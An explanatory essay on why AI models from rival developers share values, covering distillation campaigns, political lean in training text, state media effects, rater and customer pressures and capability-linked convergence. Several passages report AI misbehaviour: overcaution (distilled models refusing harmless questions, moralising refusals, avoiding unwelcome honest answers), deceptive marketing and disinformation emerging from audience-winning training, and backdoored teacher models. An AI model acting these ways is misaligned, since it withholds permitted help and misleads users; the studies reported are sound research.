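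The most serious challenge comes from ordinary prose. Tang and Yen tested their cautious and risk-accepting teachers on scenarios in which an AI agent must choose between its task and avoiding harm to people. The cautious version of Qwen3 avoided the harm in 56 per cent of cases and the risk-accepting version in 25 per cent. Most of this difference passed to another company's model, IBM's Granite, which avoided the harm in 52 per cent of cases after learning from the cautious teacher's science answers and in 28 per cent after learning from the risk-accepting teacher's.

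Tang and Yen traced part of this to small word choices. At about 2 per cent of the positions in an answer, the two teachers would have written different tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "held". When Tang and Yen excluded these positions from training, the gap between the two Granite students fell from 23 percentage points to less than 10. Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not remove the effect. If values pass through visible style, that style must include patterns that no reader would notice.

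Values may also pass between models through something other than style. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, teacher models passed on their opinions even through some tasks made up of multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for style. It is unclear how the opinions passed in those cases.

The researchers in both studies deliberately made the teacher models different, so the results show what can pass to a student model rather than how much usually does. When Tang and Yen used teachers based on a Mistral model, the Granite students hardly differed from one another.

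### The documented campaigns

Anthropic and the US government say that Chinese developers have distilled American models on a very large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three companies of collecting without permission over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An exchange is a request and the model's answer. In September, Anthropic named seven companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave much larger figures. A dash in the table means the document gives no figure for that company.

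| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May–July 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May–July 2026) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July 2026) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July 2026) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April 2026) |
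| SenseTime | – | – |

Laboratory experiments needed far less data to shift a student model's values. Tang and Yen started with 16,364 questions. Alibaba's reported total is about 9,000 times as many exchanges, although some of them may not have been used for training.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. They also listed OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as teacher models alongside Claude, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. Just Security reports that OpenAI had already complained about DeepSeek to a US House committee in February.

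All these figures come from the accusers. Anthropic competes with the companies it names, and it cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after mid-2025, so at least part of the list or its dates must be wrong.

The accusations concern Chinese models copying American ones. If they are correct, the copying could explain some of the resemblance between, say, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, but not why American models resemble one another. A student model with several American teachers should most strongly pick up the values its teachers share, because every teacher's answers would reinforce them.

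Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from their own models. In one ten-day period, Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests. A researcher who tested Moonshot's Kimi through the affected service could have measured Claude's values by mistake. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training, which would have exposed its models to Claude's answers on whatever its customers asked.

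### Which values travel with a skill

The campaigns mostly sought skills. Anthropic lists reasoning, coding, data analysis and software tool use. But the NSA, CISA and FBI also mention customer-service dialogue and character creation in Alibaba's campaign, and "coach/assistant capabilities" in DeepSeek's. A model that learns these from another model is likely to learn some of its manner too.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. A grader can pass on its preferences without writing anything for the student to copy. Tang and Yen tested a version of this, with teachers that only scored what the students wrote. Granite, one of the students, avoided harm in 43 per cent of cases after being scored by the cautious teacher and 33 per cent after being scored by the risk-accepting one. However, those teachers scored every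 token, and a single grade for a whole answer carries much less information.

In another case, DeepSeek seems to have used Claude's writing skill to teach its own models values that DeepSeek had chosen. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and believes DeepSeek did this to train its models to steer conversations away from such topics.

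Anthropic expects refusals to transfer poorly from one model to another. In February it said distilled models were unlikely to keep its safeguards, and in September it wrote that the safeguards "do not transfer". It gave no measurements, but there are good reasons to expect this. A student model learns to refuse most easily from examples of refusals, and coding tasks contain few. Some safeguards are also separate filters on a model's inputs or outputs, which a student can't copy from ordinary answers.

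*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied teacher models that had been given a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared. The teachers almost always refused when it did, but students trained on their text inherited little of this behaviour. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities could inherit considerably more. By contrast, behaviour related to benchmark tests passed even through number sequences. These results suggest that broad tendencies pass more easily than behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. Ordinary refusals probably fall in between, because dangerous requests are more varied and more common than an artificial trigger.

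Tang and Yen found no consistent link between the teacher and how often its students complied with harmful requests. This adds little to the evidence that refusals do not pass from teacher to student, because the teachers hardly differed in how often they complied. On one test, the cautious Qwen3 teacher complied with 5.0 per cent of harmful requests and the risk-accepting one with 5.5 per cent.

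Some evidence suggests that how a model refuses can also pass from teacher to student. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in a Llama-based student of DeepSeek's R1, the first sentence of the written reasoning largely determined whether the model refused. Another R1 student, built on Qwen, showed the same patterns. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually.

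Distillation can also make a model refuse more. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a model distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32 per cent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5 per cent for an ordinary assistant model. It also gave stereotyped answers more often (10.5 per cent against 4.9). The extra refusals need not have come from the teacher, since a student might imitate cautious-sounding reasoning without the judgement behind it and so refuse questions its teacher would answer. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a student can perform well and still differ from its teacher in other behaviour, depending partly on which prompts the developer uses.

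DeepSeek's models offer a rough real-world test of whether values are copied along with skills. The US agencies say the company trained R1 and V3 on the outputs of American models. But DeepSeek's model took the Chinese government's side on Xinjiang in the study by Alali and colleagues, and R1 refuses questions about Chinese politics. If the accusation is right, DeepSeek copied American models' skills and still gave its models different values on subjects that matter to the Chinese government. The models' left-leaning answers on American politics are a better candidate for values copied this way, because DeepSeek has no obvious reason to want them, although they could also have come from human writing.

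## How human text gives separate models the same starting values

Developers who never use one another's models still train on much of the same human writing. If 64 per cent of politically slanted web pages lean left, a model that learns to predict those pages well will write left-leaning continuations more often than right-leaning ones, whether or not customers want them.

Chance alone would hardly make two developers' collections differ. If each drew a million slanted pages at random from that web, the left-leaning share would have a standard error of

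$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0005,$$

or 0.05 percentage points. Only a difference in how the developers choose and filter pages could give their models noticeably different politics. Real developers do filter differently, so researchers have to measure how alike the collections remain.

### The politics of the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared three model families with public training data: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these because the families' pretraining collections share no named dataset, although collections scraped from the web may still contain some of the same pages.

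The researchers sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each pretraining collection, leaving out code and mathematics. A pair of language models then labelled each document left, neutral or right. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, this classifier had an F1 score of 0.73 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of relevant articles found. The classifier found 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, so the text may lean further left than the results suggest.

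| Training data | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Main pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuning examples | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
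| Preference pairs | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones in pretraining text, and up to 6.29 times as common in post-training data.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted articles from 94 news outlets whose politics they knew. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 per cent of these articles in the three collections the researchers could check. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because 74 of the 94 outlets were classed as left-leaning and the count included only articles the classifier had already marked as slanted.

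They also had a language model judge whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. With $S$ documents in support and $O$ opposed, a collection's stance is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}.$$

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59. The Pile scored 0.54 on the same issue. All six datasets leaned the same way on every issue. More of their documents supported than opposed welfare, environmental protection, international cooperation and civil rights. More opposed than supported free-market economics, spending cuts, limits on immigration and, by a smaller margin, tough policing. The average correlation between two pretraining collections was 0.96. Filtering changed how strongly a collection leaned on some issues, but not the direction.

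### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues then put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to the models, with 72 versions of each prompt and 30 answers to each version. They correlated each model's stances on the eight issues with those in its training data. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs, but five of these involved versions of OLMo 3. Falcon's correlation was also 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were unusable.

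A high correlation means that a model leans most strongly on the issues where its data does. Eight issues give only a rough estimate, and the 95 per cent interval for Falcon runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The issues also aren't independent, since people who support one of these policies often support several others.

The way the issues are defined also raises the figure. Support is the left-wing position on four of them and the right-wing position on the other four. Suppose a dataset scored +0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the rest, while a model scored +0.2 and −0.2. The correlation would be 1, even though the two shared only a general lean to the left. A stricter test would score every issue so that a positive number always meant left, then measure the remaining correlation.

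The figure also can't show that each model got its stances from its own data. RefinedWeb and The Pile have a correlation of 0.997, so Falcon's stances would match Pythia's training data about as well as Falcon's own. Ceron and colleagues say that their results do not establish cause.

### State media in the training text

Researchers can get better evidence of causation by adding documents to a model's training data and seeing what changes. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies in *Nature* that focuses on China.

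The researchers first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open collection of web text. They compared its Chinese pages with about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches official ideology. Some 3.1 million of the pages, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

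Commercial models have probably seen this material too. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, when given the first half of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state media, completed it 3 to almost 10 per cent of the time. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models do so considerably more often.

Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese text. They continued pretraining separate versions on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of the model's answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is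 an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

This shows that pretraining text can change a model's political answers and that the change can survive post-training. The size of the effect is less certain. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' account for general readers in Good Authority, warns that recently added documents influence a model more, so the same articles scattered through ordinary pretraining might have had a smaller effect.

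Waight and colleagues looked for the same effect in commercial models by asking the same questions in different languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers after translation into a single language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75 per cent of the time for questions about China, and 53 per cent for other questions.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues asked two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models about each country's politics, in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government compared with those in English. Good Authority reports the same pattern for a later model, GPT-5.5, in 38 countries. Countries with little press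 freedom also differ from others in many other ways, so the correlation could have other causes.

Models from rival companies therefore share a tendency that neither company has an obvious reason to want. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says the results are not evidence that AI companies set out to please these governments.

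Developers can still make a large difference. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek's R1 more favourable to China than OpenAI's GPT-4o on 99 per cent of prompts, in English as well as Chinese. A gap that wide in the same language probably reflects what DeepSeek chose to include or reward, not just the web text available to both companies.

### Whether base models already lean

If models get their starting values from human text, base models should already show them. The base models Rozado tested scored near the political center, which suggests that the lean comes from later training. But their scores were mostly indistinguishable from random answers, and he did not rule out that pretraining creates a lean that appears only once a model can answer questions properly. Ceron and colleagues found most of the stances already present in base models. In OLMo 3, the correlation between the model's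 stances and the training data was already 0.91 before supervised fine-tuning and rose to 0.96 after it.

Incoherent answers could produce both results. Suppose a base model gives a meaningful answer with probability $q$ and a random one otherwise. Random answers average out near the centre of these tests, so a model whose meaningful answers would score $s$ has an expected score of

$$q\,s + (1-q)\times 0 = q\,s.$$

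A model that would score −4 on the Political Compass if all its answers were meaningful would score −1 if only a quarter of them were. A correlation does not shrink like this, because multiplying all eight stances by the same $q$ leaves it unchanged. Rozado measured how far models were from the centre, while Ceron and colleagues mainly measured the pattern across issues. They also averaged 2,160 answers per statement, which removes much of the noise. Even so, the OLMo and Falcon base models had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four.

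A base model can also express conflicting political views. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences to complete. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", but that Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance, would "be a disaster for the American people". The assistant version described both topics neutrally. A questionnaire averages over such views, so a base model can score near the centre while writing partisan text on both sides.

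The form of the question matters for assistants too. Tam argues that forced-choice tests may create a left lean in models that would otherwise give both sides. Base models seem to show slightly more of a lean in free writing. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado asked for policy proposals for the European Union and found base models mildly left of centre, though their answers were often incoherent.

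Newer work supports a large role for post-training. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put US survey questions to the base and assistant versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They reversed the order of the options to check that the models were not just choosing by position. The base models usually gave the same answer either way, so noise can't fully explain their scores. (They dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, whose base version always chose the first option.)

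On the 2022 questions, the Falcon and Qwen base models scored near the centre, and their assistant versions scored 2.9 and 3.4 points further left. Llama's base model scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats, and its assistant version was only 1.0 point further left. All three assistants scored close to the average strong Democrat's −3.06. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it.

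In their main survey, however, they told each model to pretend to be a US voter. If the base models received the same instruction, they may have scored near the centre simply because they predicted an average voter well. Their scores would then be weak evidence about the politics of their training text.

Another method makes post-training look less important. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) used examples in the prompt to score Llama and OLMo base models, which did not answer yes or no when asked directly. Post-training then had a small or moderate effect on most questions, although it reversed the lean on several. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also points to pretraining, because models with the same pretraining had more similar cognitive biases than models with the same instruction data.

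No study here settles the dispute, but most of the results are consistent with the idea that pretraining gives models a mild lean that varies with the issue and the voice, and post-training makes it stronger and more consistent. Aldahoul and colleagues found that base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the assistants were about as consistent as strong partisans. If so, human text could explain why separate models lean the same way, but it would leave much of the lean's strength unexplained.

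### What a common source predicts

If shared human writing causes the agreement, base models from separate developers should agree before any rater or customer has influenced them. The base models in Ceron and colleagues' study mostly agreed, although Pythia slightly favoured limits on immigration while the others opposed them.

Recent base models, however, no longer isolate the effect of human text. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. Agreement between such models could come partly from the assistants' filtering and writing.

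Models trained before AI text was widespread avoid this problem, and they should also agree if shared values come from a common source. The Pile dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four pretraining collections, so chatbots cannot have started the left lean in training text. It is harder to tell whether the models of that period shared the lean, because Pythia and the GPT-3 base models that Rozado tested often failed to give usable answers.

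If models get their values from the same human text, their answers should also vary with the language of that text. Changing the language of a question should shift models from rival companies in the same direction, as the OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted across the 37 countries. But *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found almost no differences between Western languages, and training on political views in English changed the answers in the other languages too. Models evidently don't have a separate set of opinions for each language.

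Clear differences should therefore appear mainly where writing in one language differs sharply from the rest, such as when a government controls the press. They should also be larger between languages that share few written characters. In the Llama experiment, the effect of the Chinese articles spread most strongly to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. A model that instead copied its answers from another company's model should resemble that model more than it resembles others trained on similar text in the same language.

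## How raters, customers and rules push separate developers the same way

Each company runs its own post-training. If that stage strengthens a lean that models take from human text, something must push separate companies to strengthen it in the same direction. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell similar assistants to similar customers, hire people to judge answers by similar standards, and risk similar lawsuits and headlines when a model misbehaves. Even if none of them had seen another's outputs, each would probably have built a polite assistant that refuses to help make a bomb. These pressures can explain a shared political lean only if they favour the lean itself or something that comes with it.

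### Raters and reward models

In a common form of post-training, raters compare two answers to the same prompt. The company then trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer raters would prefer, and adjusts the assistant towards answers with high predicted scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result as

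$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Rewarding two models for the same behaviour moves them in the same direction, but it makes them nearly alike only if the pressure is strong. Suppose one company's model gives a cautious answer 20 per cent of the time and another's does so 50 per cent of the time. If the reward multiplies the odds of caution by 4, the figures rise to 50 and 80 per cent, and the models remain 30 points apart. If it multiplies the odds by 20, the figures rise to 83 and 95 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 12 points.

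This assumes that both companies' raters want the same thing. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven collections of ratings, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. For each collection, they trained a small network to find the main ways paired answers differed, then estimated how each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. The table gives some of their results. Anthropic published the HH-RLHF collection, and LMArena is a public site where users vote between two models' answers. In PRISM and Community Alignment, researchers asked people to start conversations about values.

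| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
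| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

These pressures conflict on refusals. Training only on HH-RLHF would push a model towards refusing harmful requests, while training only on LMArena votes would push it towards answering them. Companies can also overrule the voters. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the LMArena examples in which voters had punished refusals, a safety score rose by 37 per cent without loss of general performance.

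None of these results suggests that raters reward answers for being left-wing. PRISM's raters preferred a neutral tone, and Community Alignment's disliked answers that stressed sustainability, although many of those answers were recommendations rather than political arguments. A shared left-wing lean could still survive, because raters can only choose between the answers they are shown, and they cannot pick a right-leaning answer if both lean left. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) similarly argues that the usual ways of collecting preferences cannot teach a model certain preferences.

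Identical ratings don't guarantee identical rewards either, because companies build reward models from language models that already have leanings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to rate "love" highest, and those built on Meta's Llama "freedom". Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on both bases with the same ratings and settings. During training, the Gemma models' scores for words about achievement rose, as did the Llama models' scores for words about relationships, so the same ratings brought the two lineages closer together.

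When trained on about 77,000 pairs of answers, the two reward models stopped converging about a third of the way through. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's method preserves more of the original model. Ratings can therefore make models converge, but slowly and incompletely, at least on this one pair of values in fairly small models.

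### Traits that come along with the rewarded one

Developers also select between whole models when they train several versions and build on the one that scores best. As in Eicher's simulation, an untested trait that tends to accompany a high score will spread as well. Animal breeders call this a correlated response, and for traits that a copy inherits in full, its expected size is

$$\Delta Y = i\,h\,r\,\sigma_Y.$$

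Here $i$ is the strength of selection, in standard deviations of the score, $h$ is the correlation between the score and the trait it is meant to measure, $r$ is the correlation between that trait and the untested one, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the untested trait.

Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that raters find most polite. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Let the ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with true politeness, and let politeness have a correlation of 0.3 with left-leaning answers, which vary between versions with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. The expected shift to the left is

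$$1.54 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 5 \approx 1.8 \text{ points}.$$

If the company builds ten new versions from each winner and the same pattern holds, five rounds will move the model about 9 points to the left, even though nobody has looked at its politics. A rival that selects for politeness will drift the same way only if its politer versions also tend to give more left-leaning answers. If the correlation among the rival's versions is −0.3, its model will move right by the same amount. Training on the same human text is one reason to expect the two companies' correlations to match, so this kind of convergence may itself depend on a common source.

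Training models to win over an audience can also make them more deceptive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to do this in simulated markets, elections and social media. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Companies that compete for the same audience could all end up with models that have a trait of this kind without wanting it.

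Training for truthfulness is a more plausible source of a shared political lean than training for politeness. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training for truthfulness produced a left lean, and every developer wants truthful answers. The paper also shows that one reward can change values it doesn't directly train. The researchers used about 1,000 prompts to reward a Qwen model for treating matching left-wing and right-wing topics alike. The model's policy preferences moved towards the centre. It also began to value the lives of people of different races and religions more equally in forced choices, which the training prompts had not covered.

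### Which stage of post-training sets the values

Raters' influence depends on how much a model's values can still change when it is trained on their ratings. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic.

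Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changed the models quickly. The WildChat examples are real users' conversations with OpenAI models, and 72 per cent of the relevant ones were neutral. Training a small Llama model on them raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on the Alpaca examples, 67 per cent of which took a supportive stance, raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 0.15 and left its probability of giving a neutral one almost unchanged.

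Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on preferred and rejected answers from two popular collections, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They concluded that this hardly changed the models' values, which slightly overstates the result. On climate change, two of the three training methods raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and 0.27 with UltraFeedback, more than Alpaca had changed the Llama model on immigration. Many other shifts were 0.1 or less.

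The shifts were small mainly because the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in style rather than stance. So Bhatia and colleagues made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers on immigration as preferred, direct preference optimisation raised the Llama model's support by 0.53. Proximal policy optimisation, which penalises a model for moving far from where it started, had almost no effect. Raters can therefore change a model's values if the company shows them answers that differ in values and uses a method that allows large changes.

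Google's production models show a similar pattern for safety. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. These versions were very similar to the finished models in how often they refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones. The paper does not extend this finding to other companies' models.

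These results weaken the convergence explanation if it relies mainly on ratings, because fine-tuning examples are also an easy way to copy. Two developers who fine-tune on WildChat or Alpaca, for example, both train on OpenAI's style and stances. But companies can also converge at this stage by writing their own examples to satisfy their customers and lawyers, so tracing shared values to supervised fine-tuning doesn't show whether they were copied.

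Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from training data is often a surprisingly poor way to keep the trait out of a model. It discusses three traits that fine-tuned Gemini models have and other models lack, including confusion about dates and displays of negative emotion. A company could therefore pass a trait from its training data to its model even while selecting against it.

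### What customers reward

Most users dislike refusals. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). Ordinary answers won 36 per cent of the time, refusals on ethical grounds 8 per cent, and refusals because the model lacked some ability or information 16 per cent. (Ties are one reason ordinary answers won less than half the time.) Voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

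Voting on a test site has no consequences for the voter, so it matters whether refusals also drive people away from real products. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this from existing chat logs. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and log that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

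People may prefer a wrong answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. An explanation raised satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but refusals still scored lowest.

If customers were the main force, we would therefore expect competing companies to converge on fewer refusals, and on refusals that don't lecture. But the models tested in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* complied with only 21 per cent of its requests, and 70 per cent of their refusals gave ethical reasons. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was 92 per cent. Refusals of this kind fared worst with Chatbot Arena's voters. Some of the requests may have been sensitive enough for users to accept a refusal, but customer demand does not easily explain the moralising.

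User opinion may also adapt to what models do. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) asked people whether a chatbot's response was ethically appropriate. How the chatbot responded explained about 22 per cent of the variation in their judgements, while the user's intent explained almost none. If people judge refusals by their delivery, customers will push developers harder on how models refuse than on which requests they refuse.

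Business buyers have less control over individual values than these studies might suggest. Kireyev points out that a company building a companion app or a customer-service bot on another firm's model usually can't control when that model refuses requests. Switching to another supplier also changes skill, style, speed and price. A company might choose a model for its coding and get its politics as well, which is a market form of hitchhiking. Buyers put similar pressure on every developer to offer skill at a low price, but much less pressure on them over most values.

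### Law and bad publicity

Customers mostly push against refusals, so the pressure to refuse has to come from elsewhere. Phan and colleagues mention one source, the legal liability a company could face if its model defames someone or discriminates. A company may also fear a scandal more than losing a few users who wanted a forbidden answer. These risks come from particular outputs, so they encourage refusals directly, without relying on a correlation with another trait. The risks differ between countries, which would explain refusals like those of DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese politics.

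Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tracked how OpenAI's and DeepSeek's systems handled more than 400 social issues over time. They could detect policy changes that the companies had not announced, and they found differences specific to each company. These findings support the idea that developers deliberately shape what their models refuse. They also suggest that the shared pressure covers a limited set of topics and that developers make different choices about the rest.

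Developers face public pressure to make their models politically neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias, and a US order on political neutrality gives American developers another reason to aim for it. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test, which checks whether a model helps both political sides equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 per cent, GPT-5.5 90, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82 and Grok 4.3 53. Selection for even treatment would produce similar scores, like those of Google's and OpenAI's models. But pressure towards neutrality should weaken a left lean, so it can't explain why models share one.

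### Why more capable models agree more

Several studies find that models agree more as they improve. The best known is Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They took 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs of them. From the choices they estimated each model's utilities, numbers that represent how much it favours each outcome. The chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

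$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma^2$ is how much that utility varies, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ is one unit better on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84 per cent of the time.

The higher two models scored on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the more similar their utilities were. Most models also clustered together on 150 US policy proposals. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is responsible, but they didn't test this, and at least two other causes would produce the same trend:

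- **Better learning of the same text.** Larger models reproduce the patterns in human writing more accurately, so their errors shrink and they approach the same target.
- **More selection.** The most capable models usually come from companies that spend heavily on ratings and testing, so they have been through more rounds of similar pressure.
- **More distillation.** Capable models also tend to be newer, and newer models train on more text that other models wrote.

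Part of the trend could also come from measurement. Weak models answer inconsistently, and this randomness makes two models look less alike than they are. If their true utilities have a correlation of 0.8 but only half the variation in each model's measured utilities is stable, the observed correlation will be 0.4. If 90 per cent is stable, it will be 0.72. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models contradicted themselves much less often.

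Later work suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79 for types of question and 0.5 to 0.6 for types of paid work. On paid work, weak models agreed more with other weak models than with strong ones. If noise were the only cause, two weak models would agree least, so the preferences themselves probably change as models improve.

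Some of the shared preferences have no obvious commercial use. The models avoided long versions of tedious tasks, which many customers want AI to do, and ranked work in real estate near the bottom. Nearly all of them preferred abstract, reflective questions to questions people had asked on Quora. This last result is less certain, because a model wrote the reflective questions and models in the study also preferred well-written prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that neither training goals nor the need to sell a product easily explains such preferences. Direct selection is an unlikely cause of the distaste for tedious work, which leaves by-products, human text and copying as possible causes.

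The models also strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. That could easily be a by-product of ratings, since people may give low marks to truths they dislike. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare, so they couldn't check whether the preference existed before raters were involved.

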